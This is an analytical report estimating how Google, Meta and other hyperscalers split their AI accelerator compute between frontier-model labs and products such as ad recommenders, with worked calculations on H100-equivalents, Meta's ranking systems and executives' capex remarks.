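# How much of the big technology companies' AI compute goes to frontier models, and how much to existing products

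## What a hyperscaler's accelerators are used for

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres at the largest scale in the world. They own most of the specialised chips that AI runs on. Only some of those chips are used for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as Google's Gemini. The companies use others to select the ads and posts people see, answer searches and run features in office software, and they rent some to outside companies. None of the four publishes a full breakdown, so outsiders have to estimate it.

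### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does thousands of these calculations at a time, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and Meta has a smaller line called MTIA. A company's fleet is all the accelerators it owns, whatever they are used for.

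A machine-learning model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly running data through the model, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting the numbers to reduce that error, on up to many thousands of accelerators at once. Inference, or serving, means running the trained model to produce something for a user, such as a chatbot's reply or the order of posts in a feed. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ad systems need training and inference just as chatbots do, so a chip used only for training may never be used for a frontier model.

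Two measures of the computing power, or compute, used for frontier models are easy to confuse. Frontier model development covers research, experiments and training runs. It includes much more than the run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu point out that companies also spend compute on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data generation and models they never release. Lab compute also includes serving the lab's models to users. Outside estimates usually measure lab compute, which is much larger than development compute. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, produces most of the public numbers on this subject.

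Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count means little. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second, and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

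### The claims on a fleet

Epoch AI divides hyperscalers' uses of accelerators into three broad groups: renting compute to cloud customers, powering internal AI labs, and powering products. It calls their ranking by size "quite unclear". These groups don't cleanly separate frontier models from existing products, because labs both develop and serve models, and "products" combines ad ranking with all other product uses.

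Frontier model development is the use that attracts the most attention. Google's frontier division is Google DeepMind, and Meta's is Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), formed in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon also have labs, though they appear less advanced and presumably use much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100e could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

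Inference for frontier models is harder to classify because it takes place within other businesses. When a company uses Gemini through Google's paid interface for developers, the inference falls under Google Cloud. The same family of models generates AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, and that inference serves Search. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts both as DeepMind's lab compute, which is reasonable, but Google's internal accounts may classify them differently.

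Recommender systems are models that choose and order ads, posts or videos for each user. Many of them now use the transformer, the neural-network design behind chatbots, and Meta trains its own on thousands of GPUs. Recommender systems support Meta's advertising business, which is worth more than $200 billion a year, and a similar one at Google. Epoch AI considers them "likely highly lucrative and compute-intensive" for both companies, but notes that neither discloses hard numbers.

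The accelerators are also used for many smaller products, such as translation, maps and autonomous driving at Google and the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The line between this work and the lab's is unclear. Epoch AI says it does not know how much of DeepMind's research supports ordinary business rather than frontier models, and it has no rule for whether a video generator counts as "frontier".

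Cloud customers, including some frontier labs, rent accelerators that the hyperscaler owns and operates. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents mainly from Amazon and Google; OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI. A Google TPU can therefore be doing frontier work for one of DeepMind's rivals. Meta has had no cloud division, although it may start selling some capacity in 2026. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for the compute its models use in this arrangement, but OpenAI historically did not, so analysts who follow the accounts count this compute towards Anthropic's total but not OpenAI's.

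All these uses draw on the same chips, and a company cannot add many at short notice. Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue* reports that Pichai said on a podcast in 2026 that the cloud business is forgoing short-term revenue to support frontier development. He also said that the compute Google has today reflects decisions he made in 2024. His remarks are good evidence of Google's priorities, but they don't show how it divides its compute. Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* notes that he did not put a figure on the lost revenue.

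### Owned, operational, used and rented

Even with perfect knowledge of what each chip does, "the frontier share" would have several values, because people divide by different totals.

Outsiders know the number of chips owned best. Epoch AI estimates it mainly from the revenue of chip sellers, who record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer can be a firm that assembles servers, so the total includes hardware that has not yet reached a data centre. The number of operational chips excludes those in transit or awaiting installation. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operational, depending on how long installation takes.

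The chips a company uses are the ones it owns, minus any it rents out, plus any it rents from others. Google leased some short-term capacity to help meet customer demand. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google, CoreWeave and others, so it may end up using some of Google's chips. Those chips would appear under Google in a table of owners and under Meta in a table of users, so adding the two tables together would count them twice.

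Suppose a company owns 1,000,000 H100e of accelerators, of which 800,000 are running and 200,000 await installation. It rents 300,000 of those running to cloud customers. Of the remaining 500,000, recommenders, search and other products use 300,000 and the company's frontier lab uses 200,000. The lab also rents 100,000 from another cloud, bringing its total to 300,000. It splits its use of both owned and rented chips evenly between development and serving.

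| What one divides by | Total (H100e) | Lab compute within it | Lab share | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Chips operational | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Own chips in the company's own use | 500,000 | 200,000 | 40% | 20% |
| All chips the company uses, including rented ones | 600,000 | 300,000 | 50% | 25% |

The company could therefore truthfully give its frontier share as 10% or as 50%. It could give another answer if an independent frontier lab rents 200,000 H100e from its cloud. The two labs would then occupy 400,000 of the 800,000 operational H100e, or half the fleet, though the company's own lab has only a quarter. The lab's 300,000 H100e are the relevant figure for how strong the company's models could become. An estimate of how much of the world's hardware serves frontier AI would also include the tenant's chips.

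Careful tallies specify which total they use. For instance, *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) sorts Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced, and counts a tenant's chips only once.

### How much the largest owners hold

The five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. Google has the most, with about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Google's fleet came to 4.98 million H100e (90% range 4.25 to 5.85 million), about three-quarters of it TPUs and the rest Nvidia GPUs. Meta held an estimated 2.31 million (1.87 to 2.84 million), roughly a tenth of the world total. Four-fifths of Meta's compute was Nvidia hardware, and most of the rest came from AMD.

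These are estimates of ownership that the companies have not confirmed. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. By this method, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. The totals leave out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design themselves. Epoch AI says those two programmes make far fewer chips than Google's or Amazon's, so the omission probably matters little for 2025.

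The end-of-2025 totals are quickly becoming outdated. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half the capacity of the TPU fleet Google owned at the end of 2025. Google may not keep all the new TPUs, since Broadcom had planned to sell some directly to customers such as Anthropic.

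Only part of the AI compute that hyperscalers own goes to frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier labs, including DeepMind and MSL, together probably had less than half of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. Its first-pass guess is that DeepMind gets about half of Google's compute and MSL about half of Meta's.

### Chips, watts, dollars and operations

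A frontier lab's share of a company's compute depends on the unit used to measure it. If a company gives 100,000 H100s to its ad systems and 100,000 GB200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, to its frontier lab, the lab has half of the chips. Including its share of the server, a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and an H100 draws 1,453, based on figures in Epoch AI's model, so the lab has 59% of the power. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents, which gives the lab 72% of the operations per second. The lab's share by rental price is also 72%, at August 2025 rates of $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $1.30 for an H100. If labs tend to get the newest hardware, counting chips will understate their share of compute.

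Spending is a less accurate measure of compute when Google is included. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. The same budget would then buy about 1.8 times as many chip-hours, so a split by spending would understate the share of compute going to whichever use runs on TPUs. Capex is even less precise because it also includes buildings, ordinary servers and, for Amazon, warehouses.

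The rated power of the chips is only about half of what a data centre draws, because servers, networking and cooling take the rest. Companies quoting gigawatts do not always say which figure they mean.

The H100e is based on operations per second, a measure that suits training best. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which the H100e does not measure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two companies with equal H100e may therefore differ a good deal in how many users they can serve.

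### Evidence in place of a published split

Hyperscalers report their total capex every quarter. They do not say how much of it goes to AI chips, let alone which teams get the chips. What outsiders have instead is a mixture:

- Remarks by executives. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. This is the nearest thing to an official split, but Cloud includes paid Gemini inference, so the remark does not isolate DeepMind.
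- Company filings and spending guidance, which group costs by business purpose and usually mix compute with salaries, buildings or other items.
- Engineering papers and announcements of particular clusters. These are precise about one model or one site and leave the rest of the fleet dark.
- Disclosures from the other side of a rental. OpenAI has published its total data-centre power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which limits how much of its landlords' capacity it can be using.
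- Press reports of cloud contracts and internal allocation disputes.
- Estimates by analysts.

The analysts' figures address the split most directly but are the hardest to check. For example, Epoch AI cites an estimate, based on off-hand remarks on a podcast, that Meta used 50 to 60% of its GPUs for recommender systems in mid-2025.

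## How ranking and recommendation models consume accelerators

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's recommender systems have a fraction of a second to pick a handful of ads and posts from millions of candidates. They choose again whenever the person scrolls far enough to need more content. Each choice takes little compute, but the total is large because there are so many choices, the models score many candidates for each one, and Meta keeps retraining the models on new data.

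### What happens to one request

An ad request starts with retrieval, which at Meta cuts tens of millions of possible ads to a few thousand. Meta (2024), announcing its ad retrieval system Andromeda, said that retrieval processes about a thousand times as many ads as the later steps. Retrieval models therefore have to use little compute per ad.

In the next stage, early ranking, a somewhat larger model scores the few thousand ads and keeps the best few hundred. Final ranking then uses the largest model the company can run while a person waits. For each remaining ad, this model predicts the probability of a click, a purchase or whatever else the advertiser wants.

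An auction decides which ad to show. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 for a click and the model gives its ad a 1% chance of getting one, while a bakery bids $0.50 and its ad has a 5% chance. Showing the shoe ad is worth 2 cents on average and the bakery ad 2.5 cents, so the bakery wins. Real auctions also consider other things, such as the quality of the ad. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *LLaTTE*, an account of Meta's models of user behaviour, that the predicted probabilities also feed into auction prices. An inaccurate model can therefore lead to both worse ads and wrong prices.

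Ordinary posts go through much the same process without the bids. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu et al., 2019) describes how Facebook cut thousands of relevant posts to a few tens, using a light model to filter them and a heavier one to rank those that remained. Nearly all the accelerator time goes to the predictions, because the final sorting, like the auction, is simple arithmetic.

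### Embeddings and the time limit

Much of a recommender's input is a list of identifiers: the pages a person follows, the ads they clicked, the device they use. An identifier is only a label, so the model keeps a large table with a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Training adjusts the rows so that identifiers that predict similar behaviour have similar numbers. To score an ad, the model looks up the rows for the person and the ad, combines them, and passes the result through ordinary neural-network layers.

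Embedding tables strain a chip's memory more than its computing capacity. Gupta and colleagues (2019) measured 0.25 operations per byte read for a table lookup, against 141 for a layer of an image-recognition network. At the time, one model's tables took up to tens of gigabytes. The tables of Meta's largest serving models have since approached a terabyte, according to its announcement of the Adaptive Ranking Model, a newer ad-ranking system (Meta, 2026). No single GPU can hold that much, so Meta spreads the tables over several. A recommendation model can therefore occupy much of a GPU's memory while using little of its computing capacity.

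The time limit also affects how many chips a company needs. Gupta and colleagues report limits of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. When a job ran over, Facebook's system stopped it, and the person got poorer recommendations. The Adaptive Ranking Model works within roughly 100 milliseconds, whereas people will wait seconds for a chatbot. A company can run training jobs at night, but it has to rank a feed when someone opens it. It needs enough chips for the busiest moment of the day, so some are underused at quieter times.

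### Retraining on fresh behaviour

Recommenders need continual training because new ads and posts arrive constantly, people's interests change, and a model trained on last month's clicks gradually gets worse at predicting today's. Meta (2025) continuously retrains GEM, its largest ads model, and notes that this differs from the practice for large language models. Google's search ads have the same problem, and *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes techniques suited to online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data comes in.

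Ads add another difficulty, because people may buy days after seeing an ad. If Meta trains on the past 90 minutes, it wrongly counts many eventual buyers as people who didn't buy. If it waits a day or a week, the labels are more accurate but the data is older. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta Lattice* that a model trained only with the 90-minute window consistently did about 1% worse than one trained with a one-day window.

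The usual fix was to train a separate model for each window or to pass over the data again as each window closed. Either approach multiplies the training compute by the number of windows. Luo and colleagues instead assign each ad view at random to one window and train a single model on the mixture. The model has a separate output for each window, and Meta uses the output for the longest window when it serves ads. Because the outputs share most of the model, the recent data still improves the predictions.

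### How many chips serving takes

The number of chips needed to serve a recommender is roughly:

chips = (requests per second × candidates scored per request × operations per candidate) ÷ (operations per second that each chip achieves)

*ROCS* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives order-of-magnitude figures for three of Meta's production workloads. Ads retrieval scores about 10,000 candidates per request at about 100 million operations each, and ads ranking scores about 100 candidates at about 10 billion operations each, so each stage uses about a trillion operations per request. Ranking short videos and other unpaid content uses about a tenth as many, with 100 candidates at 1 billion operations each.

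Chips run well below the peak speed on their data sheets. Meta says its Adaptive Ranking Model reaches 35% of peak when serving. The rest is lost to waiting for memory, moving data between chips and handling inputs of uneven length.

In this illustrative example, the candidate and operation counts come from Chen and colleagues, but the traffic and chip speed are assumptions. Suppose there are 10 million ad requests per second and each H100 achieves 500 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of its peak 8-bit speed.

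| Stage (illustrative) | Candidates per request | Operations per candidate | Operations per request | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads retrieval | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 20,000 |
| Ads ranking | 100 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 20,000 |
| Ads ranking with a model ten times larger | 100 | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 200,000 |

The company needs 40,000 H100s with the original ranking model and 220,000 with the larger one. Both figures double if peak traffic is twice the average. Counting only arithmetic, one H100 would finish a request's ranking with the larger model in 20 milliseconds, which is within the time limit, so cost is the bigger obstacle in this example.

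The 180,000 extra H100s would cost about $2 billion a year at $1.30 an hour, the rental price in August 2025. Meta's ad revenue in 2025 was just over $196 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Bets That Its Ad Machine Can Fund Its AI Dreams*, so the larger model would have to raise it by about 1% to pay for itself. Xiong and colleagues estimate from a fitted trend that a tenfold increase in an online ranking model's operations cuts its prediction error by 0.13 to 0.27%, depending on whether they make the model wider or deeper or give it a longer history of the user. They value a 0.25% cut at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. On these figures, simply making the model ten times larger would lose money. My traffic assumptions could easily be wrong by enough to change that, but Meta also calls adding hardware by brute force "economically unsustainable".

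The example is too rough to establish how much of Meta's fleet serves ads. Its 40,000 H100s would be under 2% of the 2.31 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2025, and 220,000 would be nearly 10%. But the example's 10 million requests per second is a little under a trillion a day, and Xiong and colleagues say that Meta's ads ranking model handles trillions a day. The other inputs are also rough. If each of the four inputs were off by a factor of three, and all the errors pushed the answer the same way, the answer would be off by a factor of 81.

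### Sharing work between candidates

A larger model need not use proportionally more compute, because much of the work for one request is the same for every candidate. For example, the person's history is the same for every ad, so a model that processes it separately from the ads can do so once and reuse the result. Chen and colleagues express the average number of operations per candidate as the operations specific to that candidate plus the shared operations divided by the number of candidates.

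Another illustrative model needs 10 billion operations per candidate, 9 billion of them to process the person's history. Without sharing the history computation across candidates, scoring 100 candidates takes 1,000 billion operations. With sharing, it takes 9 billion plus 100 times 1 billion, or 109 billion. A model ten times larger would need 1,090 billion with sharing, only 9% more than the original without it.

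Real gains are smaller, because models lose some accuracy when they can't combine information about the person and the ad early on. Chen and colleagues replayed production traffic on H100 servers and found that sharing let the same hardware handle 196% more requests in ads retrieval, 62% more in ads ranking and 47% more in short-video ranking. For short videos, Meta had already used part of the saving to run a larger model. This seems to be common, so an efficiency gain in recommenders doesn't necessarily free any chips for a frontier lab.

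Better software raises the achieved speed in the formula. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites the low-level code running on the chips. Meta reports that the agent raised Andromeda's throughput on Nvidia GPUs by over 60%, so the same traffic would need about 38% fewer GPUs.

A similar formula gives the accelerator time for training: examples × operations per example ÷ achieved speed. One of the ad-click models that Luo and colleagues describe needs 20 billion operations per training example. At the speed assumed above, a single pass over 100 billion examples would take 46 H100s one day. That is a small amount, but Meta has hundreds of serving models, and its engineers try out many versions of each. Xiong and colleagues used 128 H100s for each version they tested.

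### Moving work out of the request

Meta does much of its ranking computation in advance because doing it while a person waits is so expensive. Xiong and colleagues split their ranking system in two. A large model reads thousands of a person's past actions and compresses them into 2,048 numbers, which a small online model looks up when it ranks ads. The large model performs over 45 times as many operations on the history as the small one. It runs only when the person does something informative, usually a purchase, and it has its own cluster of H100s.

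About half of any improvement in the large model carries over to the ads people see, because the summary has to be short and can be somewhat out of date. The system still raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 4.3% on Facebook Feed and Reels, with no measurable delay. Meta expects to go further, and its *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that quality rises with the logarithm of compute and shows no sign of levelling off. Extra compute improves accuracy less in the large offline model than in the online one, but the offline model isn't subject to the time limit.

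The serving formula doesn't capture this work, because the amount of computation depends on how often people buy things and how much of their history the model reads. An estimate based on Meta's traffic would omit it even if the traffic figures were exact.

### GEM and the models it teaches

Meta uses its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) to train hundreds of smaller serving models. GEM never has to answer a request within the time limit, so Meta can make it far larger than the models that do. The smaller models learn through knowledge distillation, which means they train on GEM's predictions as well as on what people actually did. A predicted 3% chance of a click gives a small model more information than the single fact that one person didn't click.

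GEM's predictions can be stale by the time a small serving model trains on them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them with the latest data. The serving models also reuse some of GEM's embeddings and parameters. For products that GEM's training data doesn't cover directly, GEM's predictions are used to train an intermediate model, which is then used to train the serving models. GEM needs GPUs for training, for experiments, and for producing the predictions that the smaller models learn from. Meta credited GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025.

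The training run has since grown. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), it uses several thousand latest-generation GPUs and achieves 20 to 25% of their peak speed, about twice the earlier efficiency. The total operations used for training grew fourfold in 12 months. If Meta is counting the operations it actually performed, the GPU capacity used only about doubled, because efficiency also about doubled.

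Several thousand GPUs is a lot for one model but a small part of Meta's fleet. Even 10,000 GB200s would be about 25,000 H100e, roughly 1% of what Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2025. If recommenders use a large share of Meta's compute, most of that share must go to serving, the many smaller models and experiments.

Luo and colleagues report that their teacher models used about one GPU for every 100 that the student models used, so their evaluations leave out the teachers' compute. If the same ratio held for GEM, its students would use hundreds of thousands of GPUs. I would not rely on this estimate, because GEM is a different and probably much larger teacher.

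### Lattice, Andromeda and the Adaptive Ranking Model

Meta (2023) introduced Lattice to reduce the number of models it had to maintain. Meta used to train a separate model for each of thousands of combinations of product and goal, such as clicks on video ads. Lattice trains one model for several related combinations. In one test, Luo and colleagues merged two click models that needed 20 billion and 12 billion operations per training example. The combined model used about a third fewer operations and made better predictions for both products.

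Lattice also lets the small models use a teacher's results while serving. In the background, the teacher processes the ads that each person is most likely to see and stores the results for a few hours. The small model uses a stored result when one exists, which was true for about 60% of lookups. In a test with a 2.7-billion-operation teacher and a 0.42-billion-operation student, this cut the student's error by 0.24%, compared with 0.12% for ordinary distillation. Luo and colleagues report that Lattice as a whole improved Meta's main revenue-related metrics by 10%, ad quality by 11.5% and conversions by up to 6%, while using 20% less capacity.

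Meta's Andromeda uses larger models for ad retrieval, where the number of candidate ads had made them impractical. It arranges ads in a tree so the model can reject a whole branch without scoring every ad in it. It also uses more complex models for the most valuable groups of ads and simpler ones when computing capacity is short. Meta reports that Andromeda found 6% more of the relevant ads and improved ad quality by 8% on selected segments.

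Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model uses a very large model to serve live requests. It chooses a model size for each request based on what Meta knows about the person and their intent, and it reuses its processing of the person's history across candidates, as Chen and colleagues describe. Meta launched it on Instagram in late 2025 and reports 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate for targeted users.

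Meta compares the complexity of its ads ranking model to that of leading language models, which use roughly 10 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word). By that comparison, ranking 100 ads for one request takes about as much arithmetic as generating 100 tokens of chatbot output, or a short paragraph. Ads ranking used to take much less computation.

All these gains are company figures that outsiders can't check. Some apply only to selected users or ads, and they measure improvement over different earlier systems, so they can't be added together. They are evidence that Meta has a commercial reason to keep giving recommenders more compute, but they don't show how many GPUs any of these systems uses in service.

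It is also hard to tell from the type of chip whether a company will use it for ranking models or language models. PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* describes tests of GEM's code on Nvidia B200s in Meta's clusters, and Andromeda uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Companies also buy such chips for language models, so a large order of new Nvidia GPUs doesn't mean that Meta intends them for its frontier lab. The two kinds of work also overlap. Xiong and colleagues feed their ranking models content descriptions generated by versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models.

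### Workload shares from 2019 to 2022

Gupta and colleagues found that recommendation models took up to 79% of AI inference cycles in a production data centre at Facebook, as Meta was then called, with three types of recommendation model alone taking up to 65%. Facebook engineers reported in later papers that recommenders accounted for over 50% of the company's demand for AI training.

The 79% is a share of CPU time, and Facebook then ran this inference on CPUs, including three generations of Intel servers. Embedding lookups alone took nearly 15% of all AI inference cycles, largely because the CPUs spent so much time fetching data from memory. GPUs have much faster memory and far more arithmetic capacity, so the same mix of models would take different shares of GPU time.

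The other 21% went mostly to models for tasks such as recognising images, from before large language models became a major product. Today the total also includes chatbots and a frontier lab with its own large training runs. Recommenders have grown enormously too, so their share could have risen or fallen, and the old figures can't show which. The training figure has the same limitation and also excludes serving.

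The podcast-based estimate that recommenders accounted for 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025 is close to the old training figure, but that may be a coincidence. Meta's engineering papers from 2025 and 2026 report measurements of individual systems, such as GEM's speed or the traffic one server can handle. Lattice's 20% power saving is closer to a fleet-wide measurement because Luo and colleagues measured it across a representative set of ad models, but they don't give the saving in megawatts.

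## Meta: what the company has said about GPUs for ads, feeds and frontier models

Meta's executives have said more than its engineers about how the company divides its GPUs, usually because investors wanted to know what the spending was for. A few of their remarks are precise enough to use in calculations. Over time, these remarks also show Meta's priority shifting from recommender systems towards frontier models.

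### The GPUs that Meta ordered for Reels

In 2022 Meta was short of GPUs for Reels, its short-video format, which slowed its effort to catch up with TikTok. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from accounts that a person followed, whereas Reels picks videos from anyone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that this had expanded the pool of candidates from thousands to hundreds of millions. In response to the shortage, Zuckerberg decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the feeds, and then to double the order.

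Mark Zuckerberg didn't know what the extra GPUs would be for, but he told Patel he had expected to use them to train large models, probably for something to do with content. On an earnings call in February 2024, he similarly said he had wanted enough capacity for Reels and one more AI service of the same size.

Meta therefore intended about half of that order for recommender systems and held the rest in reserve, which later proved useful for Llama. The same split can't be assumed for Meta's whole fleet, because its older GPUs were already used for recommendations and Zuckerberg did not say how the company divided the new ones when they arrived.

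### The 600,000 target

In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or almost 600,000 H100 equivalents including its other GPUs. He also said that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and that it was training Llama 3, so readers could easily take the 600,000 as the compute Meta was devoting to frontier models.

His other remarks from that period suggest otherwise. On the February 2024 call he said Meta's training clusters were only part of its infrastructure. He told Patel a lot of the company's GPUs went to training the models behind Reels and the feeds. He also said Meta probably needs much more inference, relative to training, than most AI companies because so many people use its apps. The two clusters Meta was then using for its largest language models had about 24,000 GPUs each.

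The 600,000 was therefore a target for the whole fleet. Zuckerberg gave no percentages for the uses within it.

### What "the majority" meant in 2025

Meta came closest to publishing a split in January 2025. It planned capex of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year, and Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said most of it would continue to go to the core business. In April, Meta raised the range to $64 billion to $72 billion and repeated the statement.

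Meta uses "core business" for everything other than generative AI, including ordinary servers, so investment in the core business doesn't mean that recommender systems were getting most of the new GPUs. On the January call, for example, Li described growth in non-AI capacity as investment in the core business. Meta needed that capacity to handle more activity on its apps and to replace old machines.

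The guidance does put some limits on the recommenders' share. Let a be the share of capex that goes to AI and c the share that goes to the core business, and assume that all non-AI spending counts as core. Non-AI spending is then 1 − a of the total. Subtracting it from the core share leaves c − (1 − a), which is the core business's AI spending. If that money all goes to recommenders, then:

recommenders' share of AI capex = (c − (1 − a)) / a

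Suppose 70% of capex goes to AI and 51%, a bare majority, goes to the core business, which includes recommenders and all non-AI spending. Non-AI spending is 30% of capex, so recommenders get the remaining 21%. That is 30% of AI capex, and generative AI gets the other 70% of it. Meta could then truthfully tell investors that most of its capex went to the core business while spending more than twice as much on generative AI as on recommenders.

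Meta did not publish a or c, so both numbers are assumptions. The table gives the recommenders' share of AI capex for other values.

| AI share of capex (a) | Core business gets 51% | Core business gets 60% | Core business gets 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 18% | 33% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| 80% | 39% | 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 46% | 56% | 67% |

The results run from 2% to 67%, so the guidance alone is a poor basis for estimating the recommenders' share. If AI accounted for half of capex or less, Meta could have met its guidance without buying any GPUs for recommenders. Near the 30% case, each extra percentage point of capex for the core business raises the recommenders' share by about 1.4 points, and each extra point for AI raises it by about one. The core share is also harder to guess than the AI share, because "the majority" could mean anything above half.

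Two of the assumptions could bias the result. Generative AI also needs ordinary servers, for example to store and prepare training data. If a fifth of non-AI spending supported generative AI, the recommenders' share would rise from 30% to 39%. But the core business also uses AI for tasks other than recommendations, such as detecting banned content, and their cost would have to be subtracted from the 30%.

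Meta also raised its spending plan during the year, and by October 2025 it expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion. If it gave just over half of $68 billion, the midpoint of its April range, to the core business and put the extra $3 billion entirely into generative AI, the recommenders' share would fall only from 30% to 28%. The late increase therefore matters much less than the vagueness of "the majority".

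### A year's spending and the chips in use

Even an exact split of Meta's 2025 capex would not show how the company was using its GPUs at the end of 2025, because Meta was still running chips from earlier years.

Suppose Meta began 2025 with 600,000 H100e, its target for 2024, and ended it with 2.3 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate. If recommenders got 30% of the 1.7 million added, they gained 510,000. If they already had 70% of the older chips, or 420,000, they ended the year with 930,000, or 40% of the fleet. If they had only half of the older chips, they ended with 35%. Both figures are higher than recommenders' share of the year's spending because they had a larger share of the older chips.

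Installation delays widen the gap. If a third of each team's new chips were still uninstalled in December, recommenders would have had about 44% of the running chips in the 70% case.

Some of Meta's capex goes to buildings and power equipment for later years. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li said that the company was preparing data-centre sites in stages so that it could add capacity quickly when it needed it. Meta may spend a lot on such a site in 2025 and install no GPUs there until 2027. By contrast, its teams can immediately use chips rented from other companies, but the rent mostly doesn't appear in capex.

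Meta can move a GPU from one team to another after buying it. A budget written in January shows how the company planned to use its chips, and that plan can change before they arrive.

### The turn to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta formed MSL in the middle of 2025, a few months after it had promised most of the year's capex to the core business. On the October call, an analyst asked Li why she was confident that the planned spending would pay off. In part of her answer, she divided the growth in 2026 capex into MSL, "core AI" and non-AI spending. She said all three would grow, but MSL's needs would grow the most.

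Her categories fit the formula well because core AI and non-AI spending together make up the core business. But "the most" is ambiguous. MSL's share of capex had to rise if she meant the fastest percentage growth, whereas it could have fallen if she meant the most dollars.

Suppose generative AI got 49% of capex in 2025, as in the 30% case, and all of this counts as MSL's. Meta's latest range for 2026 has a midpoint of $140 billion, $69 billion more than 2025's. If the three categories divided the extra money almost equally, with MSL slightly ahead, MSL's share would drop to about 41%. If MSL got 60% of the extra money, its share would rise to about 54%. Li's remark would be true in both cases.

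Zuckerberg was clearer about priorities, telling the analysts that the extra compute would go mainly to AI research and new AI work, and that Meta could use any left over to improve recommendations and ads. He said the apps and ads business was running in a "compute-starved state" because Meta was taking a lot of its resources for future projects. According to Meta's transcript, the company kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding that it wanted more, especially in the core business.

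Zuckerberg had a reason to say this, because he was defending a large increase in spending and investors would worry less about overbuilding if the ads business could use any surplus profitably. But saying that MSL came first did not help his case with investors, who can measure the returns on ads much more easily than the returns on research. Li also said that both MSL and the core business would have liked more capacity. By late 2025, MSL was probably taking GPUs that the ads and feed teams could have used profitably.

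On the call for the fourth quarter of 2025, in January 2026, Li said that Meta had doubled the number of GPUs it used to train GEM, its largest ads model. This is good evidence that Meta was still investing in ads models, but the added GPUs would have been well under 1% of its fleet, so we can't infer much from the doubling about the overall split.

On the same call, Meta forecast 2026 capex of $115 billion to $135 billion. It attributed the growth to both MSL and the core business, but this time did not say which would get the majority.

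### Language models and ranking

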